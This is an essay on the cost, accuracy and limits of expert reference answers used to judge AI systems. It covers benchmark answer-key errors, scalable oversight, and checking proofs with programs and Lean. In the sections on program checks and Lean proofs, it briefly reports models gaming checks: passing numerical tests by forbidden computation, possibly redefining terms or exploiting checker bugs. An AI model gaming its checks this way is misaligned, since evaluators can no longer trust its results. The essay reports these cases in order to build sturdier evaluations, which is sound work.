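Hourly pay in 2026 varies widely by country and field. The legal experts who worked on *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese test of legal advice, had master's degrees in law and earned $15 an hour through an annotation company. The psychologists who labelled the data for *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) earned $45, compared with $25 to $30 for local research assistants. GDPval's valuation works out to about $54 an hour. The illustrative item would cost $300 at $15 an hour and $900 at $45, instead of $3,000.

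The $150 rate is therefore what scarce specialists earn. It is in line with the top of the Soohak price list, where $3,623 for a problem that took three eight-hour days would be about $151 an hour. But Son and colleagues paid only for accepted questions, so an expert who expects half her questions to be rejected can expect to earn only about half that rate.

Ordinary labels cost much less than expert reference answers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowdworkers label an example cost 41 pence in total, and the paper puts the cost of a self-hosted model at no more than a quarter of a cent. It also says there are too few experts to label large amounts of data from scratch.

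Laboratories' total spending is much harder to estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues say they paid their experts well but don't give a rate. If the estimate of about $1 million for GDPval is even roughly right, testing is probably not the main expense. Training could cost far more because it uses many more questions. A hundred thousand references at $3,000 each would cost $300 million.

### Checking a draft instead of writing

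Having a model write the reference answer and an expert check it can reduce the cost. Krumdick and colleagues found that verified model answers worked about as well as human ones, so the saving depends on how much less expert time checking takes than writing.

Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search Japanese medical sources and propose a new version of every criterion. The specialists adopted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, went back to a plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Each case had roughly 13 criteria, so on average the specialists wrote fewer than one per case from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the criteria without change. But HealthBench's physicians had already decided what each case should test and how much each point should count, and the Japanese team set out to avoid repeating that work.

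If an expert spends one hour correcting a draft instead of six writing an answer, the cost per item in the formula falls from $3,000 to $1,750. Most of that is now the cost of the checks, which are still needed. They also matter more, because an expert who reads a plausible draft may accept something she wouldn't have written herself. Hisada and colleagues worried about this, so their second round of physicians didn't know which criteria had come from the model. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a panel of 11 physicians saw each proposed edit as before-and-after text and had to give a reason for approving or rejecting it.

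The saving also depends on how often the draft is right. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the cost of having a model try a task once, having an expert review the result, and having the expert do the task herself if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the model's own cost, which is tiny, this is

expected cost = $86 + (1 − share of attempts that are good enough) × $361.

GPT-4o's work beat the human professional's on 12.5% of tasks, which puts the cost at $402, more than the $361 it costs without the model. At GPT-5's 39%, the cost is $306. Both models are now old, and a current one that succeeded 80% of the time would lower the cost to $158. But the cost can't fall below the $86 for the review, so the most anyone can save is about three quarters. The saving is also greatest on tasks the model usually gets right, where an AI judge least needs a reference.

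Using a model to draft a reference also makes the standard depend on that model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much useful work AI systems do per unit of energy, had two references for each of 220 GDPval tasks, one by an expert working alone and one by an expert using AI. Its main analysis uses the references from experts working alone, so that the standard doesn't depend on any particular model.

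### Spreading the cost over many answers

Each PaperBench rubric took an expert several full days to write, spread over weeks of reading, drafting and review, but reusing it with an AI judge is cheap. An expert would need tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand, while OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66, working through the rubric one criterion at a time. Starace and colleagues ran 646 attempts. Grading them all by hand at 20 hours each would have taken almost 13,000 expert hours, while the AI judge would have cost at most about $43,000.

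This sacrifices some accuracy. When Starace and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, it scored 0.83 on F1, the combination of precision and true-positive rate from the previous section. A judge more than ten times as expensive scored 0.84. It was also hard to train other people to write rubrics to the researchers' standard, so the bottleneck moved from graders to rubric writers.

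GDPval had no reusable criteria, so professionals compared each model's work with a human's, using three attempts per task and three graders per attempt. Over 220 tasks, every new model requires 1,980 comparisons, or about $170,000 if each costs $86. An automatic grader trained to imitate the professionals agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. As Yang and colleagues point out, grading by hand also gets more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer, whereas a written criterion can apply to any number of attempts.

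Some designers save money by choosing answers that are easy to check. A FrontierMath contributor explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each problem must end in a single exact number, however abstract the question, so nobody has to read a proof. This made a set of hundreds of problems feasible. The ten problems in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) ask for proofs, each of which needs an expert referee. But when only the final number is checked, a faulty argument that reaches the right answer passes just as a sound one does.

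Other researchers reuse existing answers. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) takes 81 German law cases and their model solutions, which average 7,080 words, from a university's exam-preparation course. Lawyers would have charged a great deal to write these solutions from scratch. But the course archive limits how many answers can be reused, and the researchers keep the cases private to stop models from learning them.

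### Paying for a sample

A project could also buy references for only some of its questions and use them to measure the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, references for about 140 randomly chosen answers are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At $3,000 each, those references would cost $420,000, while references for 10,000 questions would cost $30 million. The sample needed is almost the same size whether the judge has graded 10,000 answers or a million.

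The judge still has to grade all the other answers without a reference, though. The sample shows roughly how often the judge is wrong but not which answers it misjudges, and the previous section suggests that it will be wrong most often on questions it can't solve. A small sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If one verdict in a thousand is disastrously wrong, 140 audits have only about a 13% chance of including one. So sampling works much better for a test, where the aim is an average score, than for training or for work where a single mistake is serious.

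### When a reference is worth its price

Writing a reference answer for a single routine task makes no economic sense. The writer has to do the task, which costs $361 for the average GDPval task, and whoever pays for that no longer needs the model's answer.

Reusing a reference quickly lowers its cost per mistake avoided. The hypothetical judge from the previous section gives the right verdict on 60% of the questions it can't solve, and on 95% of them when it has a reference, so each use of a reference prevents 0.35 mistakes on average. A $3,000 reference used once therefore costs about $8,600 per mistake avoided. If it is used to judge a hundred answers, such as ten attempts from each of ten models, the cost falls to about $86 per mistake.

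Even $8,600 can be worth paying where mistakes do serious damage. When professionals re-examined GPT-5's losing work on GDPval, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes, which they acknowledge can be disproportionately high in some fields, out of their savings estimates. A company about to use a model for thousands of medical or financial decisions would get good value from a few hundred expert references, even at several times the price assumed here. For a frontier laboratory, $3 million for a thousand references is a small part of the cost of developing a model.

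So cost is often a weaker objection to expert references than it sounds. It is strongest when training uses a very large number of different questions, because each question needs its own reference and may be useful only briefly.

### What money cannot buy

A separate claim is that nobody can write the reference at all. Marro and colleagues describe a situation in which people can't practically verify a reference even when a model proposes one. The formula divides by the share of items that survive review, which is then zero, so no budget is large enough. Paying $1,500 an hour instead of $150 attracts busier experts, but it doesn't help if none of them can solve the problem or check a solution.

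If only twenty people in the world can write a certain kind of question, higher pay may win more of their time, but training a twenty-first takes years. The Leipzig questions show a different shortage. The mathematicians wrote the answers in six weeks without pay, but by September only one of their 100 questions remained too hard for every model. Stump and colleagues conclude that questions written as exercises on published research have reached their limit for testing the best models. More money would buy more of these exercises, but testing the strongest models requires harder questions to which somebody still knows the answer.

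One source of reference answers is unpublished research. Many of the Leipzig contributors would have preferred to write questions about their current work, but the rules forbade it because a model might fail such a question just because it had never seen the material. First Proof's second batch does use unpublished proofs, but the supply is limited by how quickly mathematicians prove new theorems and agree to hold off publishing them.

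## How accurate expert answers remain as tasks get harder

Experts start making mistakes in reference answers long before a task becomes too hard for anyone to write one. The clearest comparison comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which audited easy and hard physics question sets in one project. Physicists, mostly at Yale, checked questions in their own subfields. They counted a question as flawed if its reference answer was wrong, or if the question was ambiguous or left out an assumption needed to reach a single answer.

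| Question set | Kind of question | Questions | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | school to Olympiad problems | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| UGPhysics | undergraduate exercises | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | advanced problems from public sources | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | original questions by experts | 202 | 86 | 43% |
| CritPt | original research-level questions | 56 | 21 | 38% |
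| CMT-Benchmark | original questions on condensed matter theory | 50 | 30 | 60% |

For the first four sets, the reviewers checked only questions where the benchmark's grader had rejected the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true shares could be higher. For the last two, they checked every question listed.

Some of the flaws are elementary. One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, where each θ is the angle between two stars. Such a ratio cannot be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The expert had derived the right expression, then made an arithmetic error. The correct answer is 2 − √2. Other flaws are hard for the writer to see. A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without specifying which of two common spin conventions it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.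 A physicist who always uses one convention could easily forget that the other exists.

### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

Experts' mistakes don't explain all of the difference between the easy and hard sets. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and this filter favours questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models can solve 80% of all the questions. The filter throws out the 760 sound questions that the models solve and keeps the other 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the expert, because a correct answer won't match the reference answer. The share of wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could solve 95% of the questions, just over half of the remaining reference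 answers would be wrong.

Expert review after the filter can catch many of these errors, but only if reviewers have time to redo the work. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The literature is a reasonable standard for established facts, though it can be wrong too, and it is less useful for questions nobody has published on.

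*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, most of which a world expert could finish in about a day or less. It did not filter out problems that models could solve, yet some of the experts' answers were still wrong. At first, several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were marked wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. If there were three such cases, the experts' original answers were right on at most 94% of the problems, compared with Astra's 98%.

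### Who decides that the expert was wrong

In the physics calculations, the experts corrected their own solutions, which is strong evidence that the originals were wrong. But the recheck started with Astra's apparent errors, so it gave nobody a reason to check problems where Astra and the expert had made the same mistake. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An automated analysis after the final runs found two more questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers expanded the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

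In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted it up to eight times, and experts inside the team made the final decision. They passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Where a question looked fixable, two outside teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). A repair could also fix the wording of the question or the worked solution, so this number isn't a count of wrong answers.

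The remaining 689 questions (28%) stayed unresolved. Settling them would have required outside authorities, knowledge the reviewers lacked, or agreement the experts couldn't reach. The team was cautious about subjects where correctness is hard to establish objectively, so some of the 689 may be disputed for reasons other than difficulty.

In the Yale audit, reviewers often disagreed about why an answer had been marked wrong. Physics PhD students examined the 250 questions from the first four sets in the table on which graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. Two students reviewed 196 of these questions and disagreed about the cause on 56, so a third review settled those cases. The final labels attributed 143 of the 250 rejections to the question or its reference, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model.

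Many of those disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader, and the model was right either way. The cases where only one of the two students thought the model had made a mistake are more telling. They made up 13 of the 84 twice-reviewed questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (15%) and 9 of the 112 from the three easier sets (8%). The numbers are small, but the students disagreed more often on the harder questions, as expected. They had read an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which probably made them agree more often than they would have unaided.

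Only one specialist handled each question in the two research-level sets, so we can't measure disagreement between specialists where it would be most interesting. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers had to solve the problems themselves to get reference answers. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of its 70 problems because they couldn't find enough people with the right expertise.

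Proofs take even longer to check. For the second batch of First Proof, the test built on unpublished proofs, Harvard reports that two or three referees read the answers to each question and gave each answer one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. According to Scientific American, the organisers paid the graders and brought them together for two days of intensive review, whereas peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

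### When the model is more accurate than the key

Suppose a model is right on 97% of questions and the answer key on 95%. Assume that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 10,000 questions, both are right on 9,215. Only the model is right on 485 (0.97 × 0.05), only the key is right on 285 (0.95 × 0.03), and both are wrong on the remaining 15. So they disagree on 785 questions, or about 8%, and the model is right in about 62% of those disagreements.

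The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies.

| Model's accuracy | Key's accuracy | They disagree on | Model right | Key right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 24% | 17% | 79% | 4% |
| 97% | 95% | 8% | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| 97% | 80% | 22% | 87% | 11% | 3% |
| 70% | 60% | 58% | 48% | 31% | 21% |

(The last three columns are shares of the disagreements.)

A mismatch with the key usually means that the model is wrong, until the model becomes more accurate than the key. Past that crossover, the key is more likely to be wrong, and most of the marks the model loses are for correct answers. The 97% model in the example scores only 92%, and a perfect model would score 95%. A model that had learned to repeat every one of the experts' mistakes would score 100% while being right 95% of the time, so the key now measures agreement with experts more than correctness. In training,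 the same key would reward the experts' errors and penalise correct answers to those questions. Giving the key to an AI judge offers little protection, since current judges usually follow the reference they are given.

A key past the crossover can still rank models. Under the assumptions above, a model's score is its true accuracy multiplied by the key's accuracy, so every score shrinks in the same proportion and the order stays the same. This fits what happened when the makers of FrontierMath, the research mathematics benchmark, corrected a large number of errors in June 2026. Scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The ranking can be distorted when one model shares more of the experts' errors than another, because the key marks those shared errors as correct.

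The assumption that experts and models make errors independently is doubtful. Models learn from textbooks and papers that experts wrote, and may well make mistakes on the same steps as specialists. If some of their wrong answers are the same, the model and the answer key disagree less often, and comparing them doesn't reveal the shared errors.

### Repairing the key

Experts can correct a faulty answer key, and AI has made the faults much easier to find, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the benchmark's makers estimated 7% of the problems were faulty at the original release. When Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample a second time, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors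 in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out a month later and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Human reviewers had missed most of these errors in ordinary review.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) suggests that errors don't always become more common as problems get harder. The revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest (38%). But Epoch removed 7 of the 50 Tier 4 problems altogether, compared with 5 of the 300 easier ones. If it removed the problems it couldn't fix, the faulty problems in Tier 4 were harder to repair.

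An AI system can point out a possible error in a reference answer, such as a wrong sign, but correcting the answer still depends on a person who can decide whether it is wrong. The FrontierMath reviewers and the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* could evidently do this for most problems. Zhai and colleagues couldn't for 689 questions, even with help from two outside teams and several frontier models.

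When reviewers can't follow the argument themselves, they may accept the AI's version because it is well written. The answer key then matches the models' answers more closely, whether or not those answers are right. In *HLE-Verified*, the models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or reference answer had been faulty. Good corrections would raise accuracy, but so would changing the key to match the models' answers. The rise can't rule out the second explanation, because the models' own attempts were part of the evidence behind the corrections.

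The other weakness is that an audit can favor the model used to choose which questions to recheck. Auditors with limited time naturally start where a strong model disagrees with the key. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 and the model is wrong on 30, including 10 where both give the same wrong answer. They disagree on 60 questions. Even if the auditors settle all 60 correctly, the 10 shared errors stay in the key. The model is right on 97% of the questions but now scores 98%, because those 10 errors count as correct. A rival that is just as accurate, but right on those 10, scores 96%, two points behind the model used in the audit.

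The Yale audit gives some idea of how much this shortcut can miss. In four sets, reviewers examined only rejected answers, so they never checked the 252 questions on which the graders had accepted an answer. On CMT-Benchmark, they checked all 50 questions and found 30 flawed. Before the audit, the grader had accepted at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's four attempts on 36 of the 50, so an audit limited to the other 14 would have missed at least 16 of the flawed questions. Not all of these were shared errors, because a model can often guess what an underspecified question was meant to ask.

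Checking the questions where the model and the key agree would also catch such errors, but it takes much more work. In the example of 1,000 questions, auditors find one wrong key answer for every 1.5 disputed questions they re-solve, but only one for every 94 among the 940 questions where the model and the key agree. Checking every agreement is feasible for a set of 50 questions, but for a large set auditors could realistically check only a random sample, which would leave most of the shared errors in the key.

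## Whether references exist only where humans can solve the task

Experts can correct a faulty answer key only if they can tell which answer is right. It is tempting to conclude that answer keys run out exactly where human ability does. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An answer can serve as a reference only if somebody knows that it is correct.
2. People know that an answer is correct only if they can solve the task.
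3. Nobody can solve a superhuman task.
4. So superhuman tasks have no reference answers, and reference-guided judging stops at the limit of human ability.

Step 1 is reasonable, because current judges usually follow a reference whether it is right or wrong. Step 3 is true by definition. Step 2 is doubtful, because people often know that an answer is right even though they could never have found it.

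### Who has argued this

The scalable oversight proposals of 2018 address a similar problem. In debate (Geoffrey Irving and colleagues), iterated amplification (Paul Christiano and colleagues) and recursive reward modelling (Jan Leike and colleagues), people judge smaller parts of a task, so nobody has to know the answer to the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that all three proposals assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The proposals therefore still depend on human answers to the parts.

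Statements from 2026 are blunter. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call human knowledge the "natural ceiling" on tests made of problems with known answers. Yang and colleagues argue that direct human supervision can't keep pace with the amount and complexity of model output. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, partly because people can still judge whether the methods worked on those models.

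None of these works goes as far as step 2. Wang and colleagues mention the ceiling because they want to get past it, using unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. *Automated alignment* makes an exception for tasks such as proving a theorem, where people can verify success. A reader who forgets these exceptions is left with the universal claim, so it helps to list the ways people can know an answer without having solved the task.

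### Recognising a solution

Mathematicians had been trying to settle the Jacobian conjecture since 1939. The conjecture was that a map that uses polynomials to send each point in space to another point must have a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had helped him find, as Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Checking it takes only calculus and algebra. You check that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

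Recognizing a correct answer takes much more work when the answer is a long argument. Google DeepMind reported marking 200 candidate solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) quotes the company's finding that only 6.5% of them, or 13, were "meaningfully correct". Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions for the second batch of First Proof, the test built on unpublished proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that people would have to repeat this work for every new AI system.

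Long proofs can also be too hard for good readers to check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo wrote the draft without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the draft's publication, several other readers had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

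*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if developers have trained the model on human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be the kind that reviewers miss.

Recognition is enough to refute step 2, but references for superhuman tasks have to come from somewhere else, because a task isn't superhuman if an expert can fully check its solution in a realistic time.

### Building the question from its answer

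Sometimes the person who sets a question can start with the answer. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 and then ask for the factors of 10,403. A laptop can find two 300-digit primes and multiply them within seconds, but factoring the product is much harder. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that factoring integers above a certain size within a set time is believed to be impossible without a general mathematical breakthrough. Someone who starts with the primes therefore knows the answer for certain, even though they couldn't have worked it out from the product.

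The method also works outside mathematics. A programmer can plant a bug in a large program and ask a model to find it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes something similar for research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, another team would try to catch them with an agent's help, and the list of hidden errors would serve as the answer key.

These references take little work to make, but they exist only for tasks that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Nobody can start from the correct theory of dark matter, for example, and work backwards to the question. Planted errors are limited to those that a person or model thought to plant. The papers may also contain real mistakes that nobody planted. A reviewer who finds one will be marked wrong because it isn't in the key, much as an incomplete reference leads a judge to reject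 a good answer.

### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody in December 2026 can look up whether a certain bill will become law by June, but researchers can record a forecast and compare it with what happened once June arrives. This requires little except time, and researchers can often avoid the wait by asking a model about events that took place after its training data ended. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests doing this with completed research projects, whose outcomes the researchers know and the model doesn't.

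But one outcome reveals little about a forecaster. Showing that somebody is right 70% of the time rather than 60% takes about 180 yes-or-no questions (at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A forecaster who answers six questions a day reaches that number in a month, while a company that makes one major strategic decision every two years would need 360 years.

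Outcomes are also incomplete when the question is what to do. A 30-year-old who asks whether to change careers finds out decades later how one choice went, but never how the other would have gone. And some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. If an AI system wrongly rates its successor as safe, developers may learn of the mistake only after deploying the successor.

### Running an experiment

In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. If it did, the Earth's motion through it should have made the speed of light appear to vary with direction. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two perpendicular beams and found no such variation. Their experiment gave an answer that the experts of the day would have got wrong.

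The same case shows how narrow such an answer can be. Michelson and Morley measured whether the speed of light differed between two directions, but physicists still had to decide what the result meant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* uses the aether as an example of flawed expert judgement, and says that both the experiment and Einstein's special relativity, published 18 years later, forced physicists to give it up.

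Experiments range from running a program, which may cost less than a cent, to clinical trials that last for years. The references in Han and colleagues' solar-cell study also came from experiments, and no expert could have known those figures from memory.

It is too dangerous to put an AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so developers test it in safer settings. They then have to judge, without an experiment to settle the question, how far the results apply to the setting they care about.

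### Programs that check an object

Open mathematics has the most developed ways of checking answers that nobody knew in advance. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HorizonMath, contains 113 problems, all unsolved except for ten included for calibration. A model submits a formula or some other definite object, and a program checks it.

One of the problems comes from a calculation in physics, which leads to an integral with a value of about 1.77425. Computers can work out this value to well over a hundred digits, but nobody had a formula for it. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

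Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula matched the integral to 140 digits. So people had a reference all along, in the form of a number, without having the answer in the form they wanted.

Other problems in the set ask for a better object than the best one published. In one, the model has to fill seven rows with six whole numbers each. Every row starts at 0 and increases, and none of the 105 differences between numbers in the same row may occur twice anywhere in the table. The largest number in the best published table is 112, so any valid table whose largest number is 111 or less is a new record. Still other problems ask for something nobody has found, such as three 10-by-10 Latin squares with a special relation between each pair.

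GPT-5.6 Sol, on its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems, including six that had been unsolved. Wang and colleagues had experts in the relevant fields verify all six.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* works in a similar way. It had 50 problems as of July 2026, each with its own checking program. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Searching through all possible tables is hopeless, but a program can compare the 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude, according to the *FrontierMath* change log.

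The checks cost little to run. Epoch AI's main cost is paying the mathematicians who formulate the problems and write the checking programs. It tests each program on variants of the problem with known solutions, so it still needs some known answers to establish that the checker works.

### What program checks miss

Adamczewski and Bloom's broadest criticism of this approach is that solving most open problems means proving that something holds in every case, not finding an object, and a program can't try every case. Epoch AI agrees that its problems have a "constructive bent", and adds that AI may be especially good at this sort of problem.

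Passing the check also may not prove that a formula is correct. Wang and colleagues accept a formula if it matches the known value to 20 digits, or to all the digits they have verified if there are fewer than 20, and they call it a strong conjecture until somebody proves it. A chance match to 20 digits is very unlikely, but mathematicians know of an integral that matches π/8 to more than 40 decimal places and then differs.

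A more practical problem is that models can match the digits by cheating, for example by submitting a program that calculates the integral numerically instead of a formula. Wang and colleagues use a language model to detect forbidden methods like this. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten problems, but another 50 of its answers passed the numerical check and failed this inspection. The score therefore depends on an AI judge that works without a reference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may sometimes accept a subtle loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

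Somebody also has to write the checking programs correctly. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs wouldn't have detected correct solutions reliably enough. In September it removed another, which asked for a counterexample to a conjecture, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for the program to check.

A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that the programs could accept. Epoch AI will still mark such a problem as solved by AI if a model was mainly responsible for a proof that the object doesn't exist and mathematicians accept the proof.

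### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, to avoid these difficulties by asking for formal proofs. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. From the 652 still open in August, he picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. Each is written in the language of Lean, a proof checker. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

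GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the four other models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. One of the three additional conjectures was Erdős's problem 1, from 1931.

Problem 1 is about sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Repeated doubling gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had brought the largest member down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it couldn't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough. No single set would have proved this, because the claim covers every fraction.

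Checking such a proof takes almost no effort. The researchers keep a trusted copy of the conjecture, and a program called Comparator checks that the model proved exactly that statement and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each logical step. Without these precautions, a model could make the conjecture trivially true by redefining one of its terms.

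Finding the proofs is expensive. With two successes in 68 attempts at up to $300 each, the cost is about $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five. Both figures are well above the $3,000 for the hypothetical expert reference in the section on costs, but nobody had managed to write these answers at any price. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29. All 17 questions now have known answers, including problem 1, where Erdős's conjecture was false.

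For the other 51, the failed attempts don't show whether the conjecture is true. Machine checking can therefore provide reference answers only where somebody, human or AI, has found a proof. That may include problems far too hard for people to solve alone, but it still leaves out the hardest ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge other limits. Researchers can include a conjecture only if they can state it using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, or short additions to them. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, sometimes because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians often regard such a result as a conclusive response to the conjecture. They call the choice of problems "a very personal and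 subjective judgement".

Epoch AI had similar reasons for not using Lean in *Open Problems*. It also worried about obscure bugs in Lean that AI systems might exploit.

### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

A Lean check establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement is the question people meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, makes this its central distinction and adds that a valid proof may also contain nothing new.

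A formal statement can fail to match the original question for several reasons. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the open library that supplied 50 of the 68 conjectures, distinguishes mistranslations of a clear question from questions that left out a detail and questions whose wording was never what the author meant. For a Lean expert who doesn't know the field, mistranslations are the easiest to fix and misworded questions the hardest.

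Erdős's problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. An AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a Lean proof related to problem 728 settled one reading of a vague question, but nobody was sure whether Erdős had meant that reading. An AI system called Aristotle later wrote a Lean proof that resolved the problem under a clarified reading.

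This risk is smaller in some fields. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which generally involve only integers and elementary operations. Statements in more abstract subjects depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition can change what the statement means.

People therefore still have to check the question. An automatic pipeline wrote 18 of the 68 Erdős statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. Checking requires much less of people than step 2 does, though. Bloom had to understand the conjectures well enough to recognise them in Lean, but he didn't have to know whether they were true.

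The check is easy to skip when many results arrive at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warns in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that in many cases nobody has systematically tested what the code proves. According to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but if a researcher labelled all 290 as proved, the Lean code wouldn't support about 38 of those labels.

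### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude over months. He published no written version, because the versions he had were more than 250,000 pages long. At 20 pages an hour, reading one would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one independently written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

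The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the Riemann hypothesis had a correct proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's announcement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several checkers, some written by different programmers and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers helps because Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI system is unlikely to find a trick that works on all of them.

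The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very clear counterexample to the argument. Mathematicians had failed to find one for over 160 years, and nobody could read this one in a realistic amount of time. People still know that it is correct, with more confidence than they have in most published proofs.

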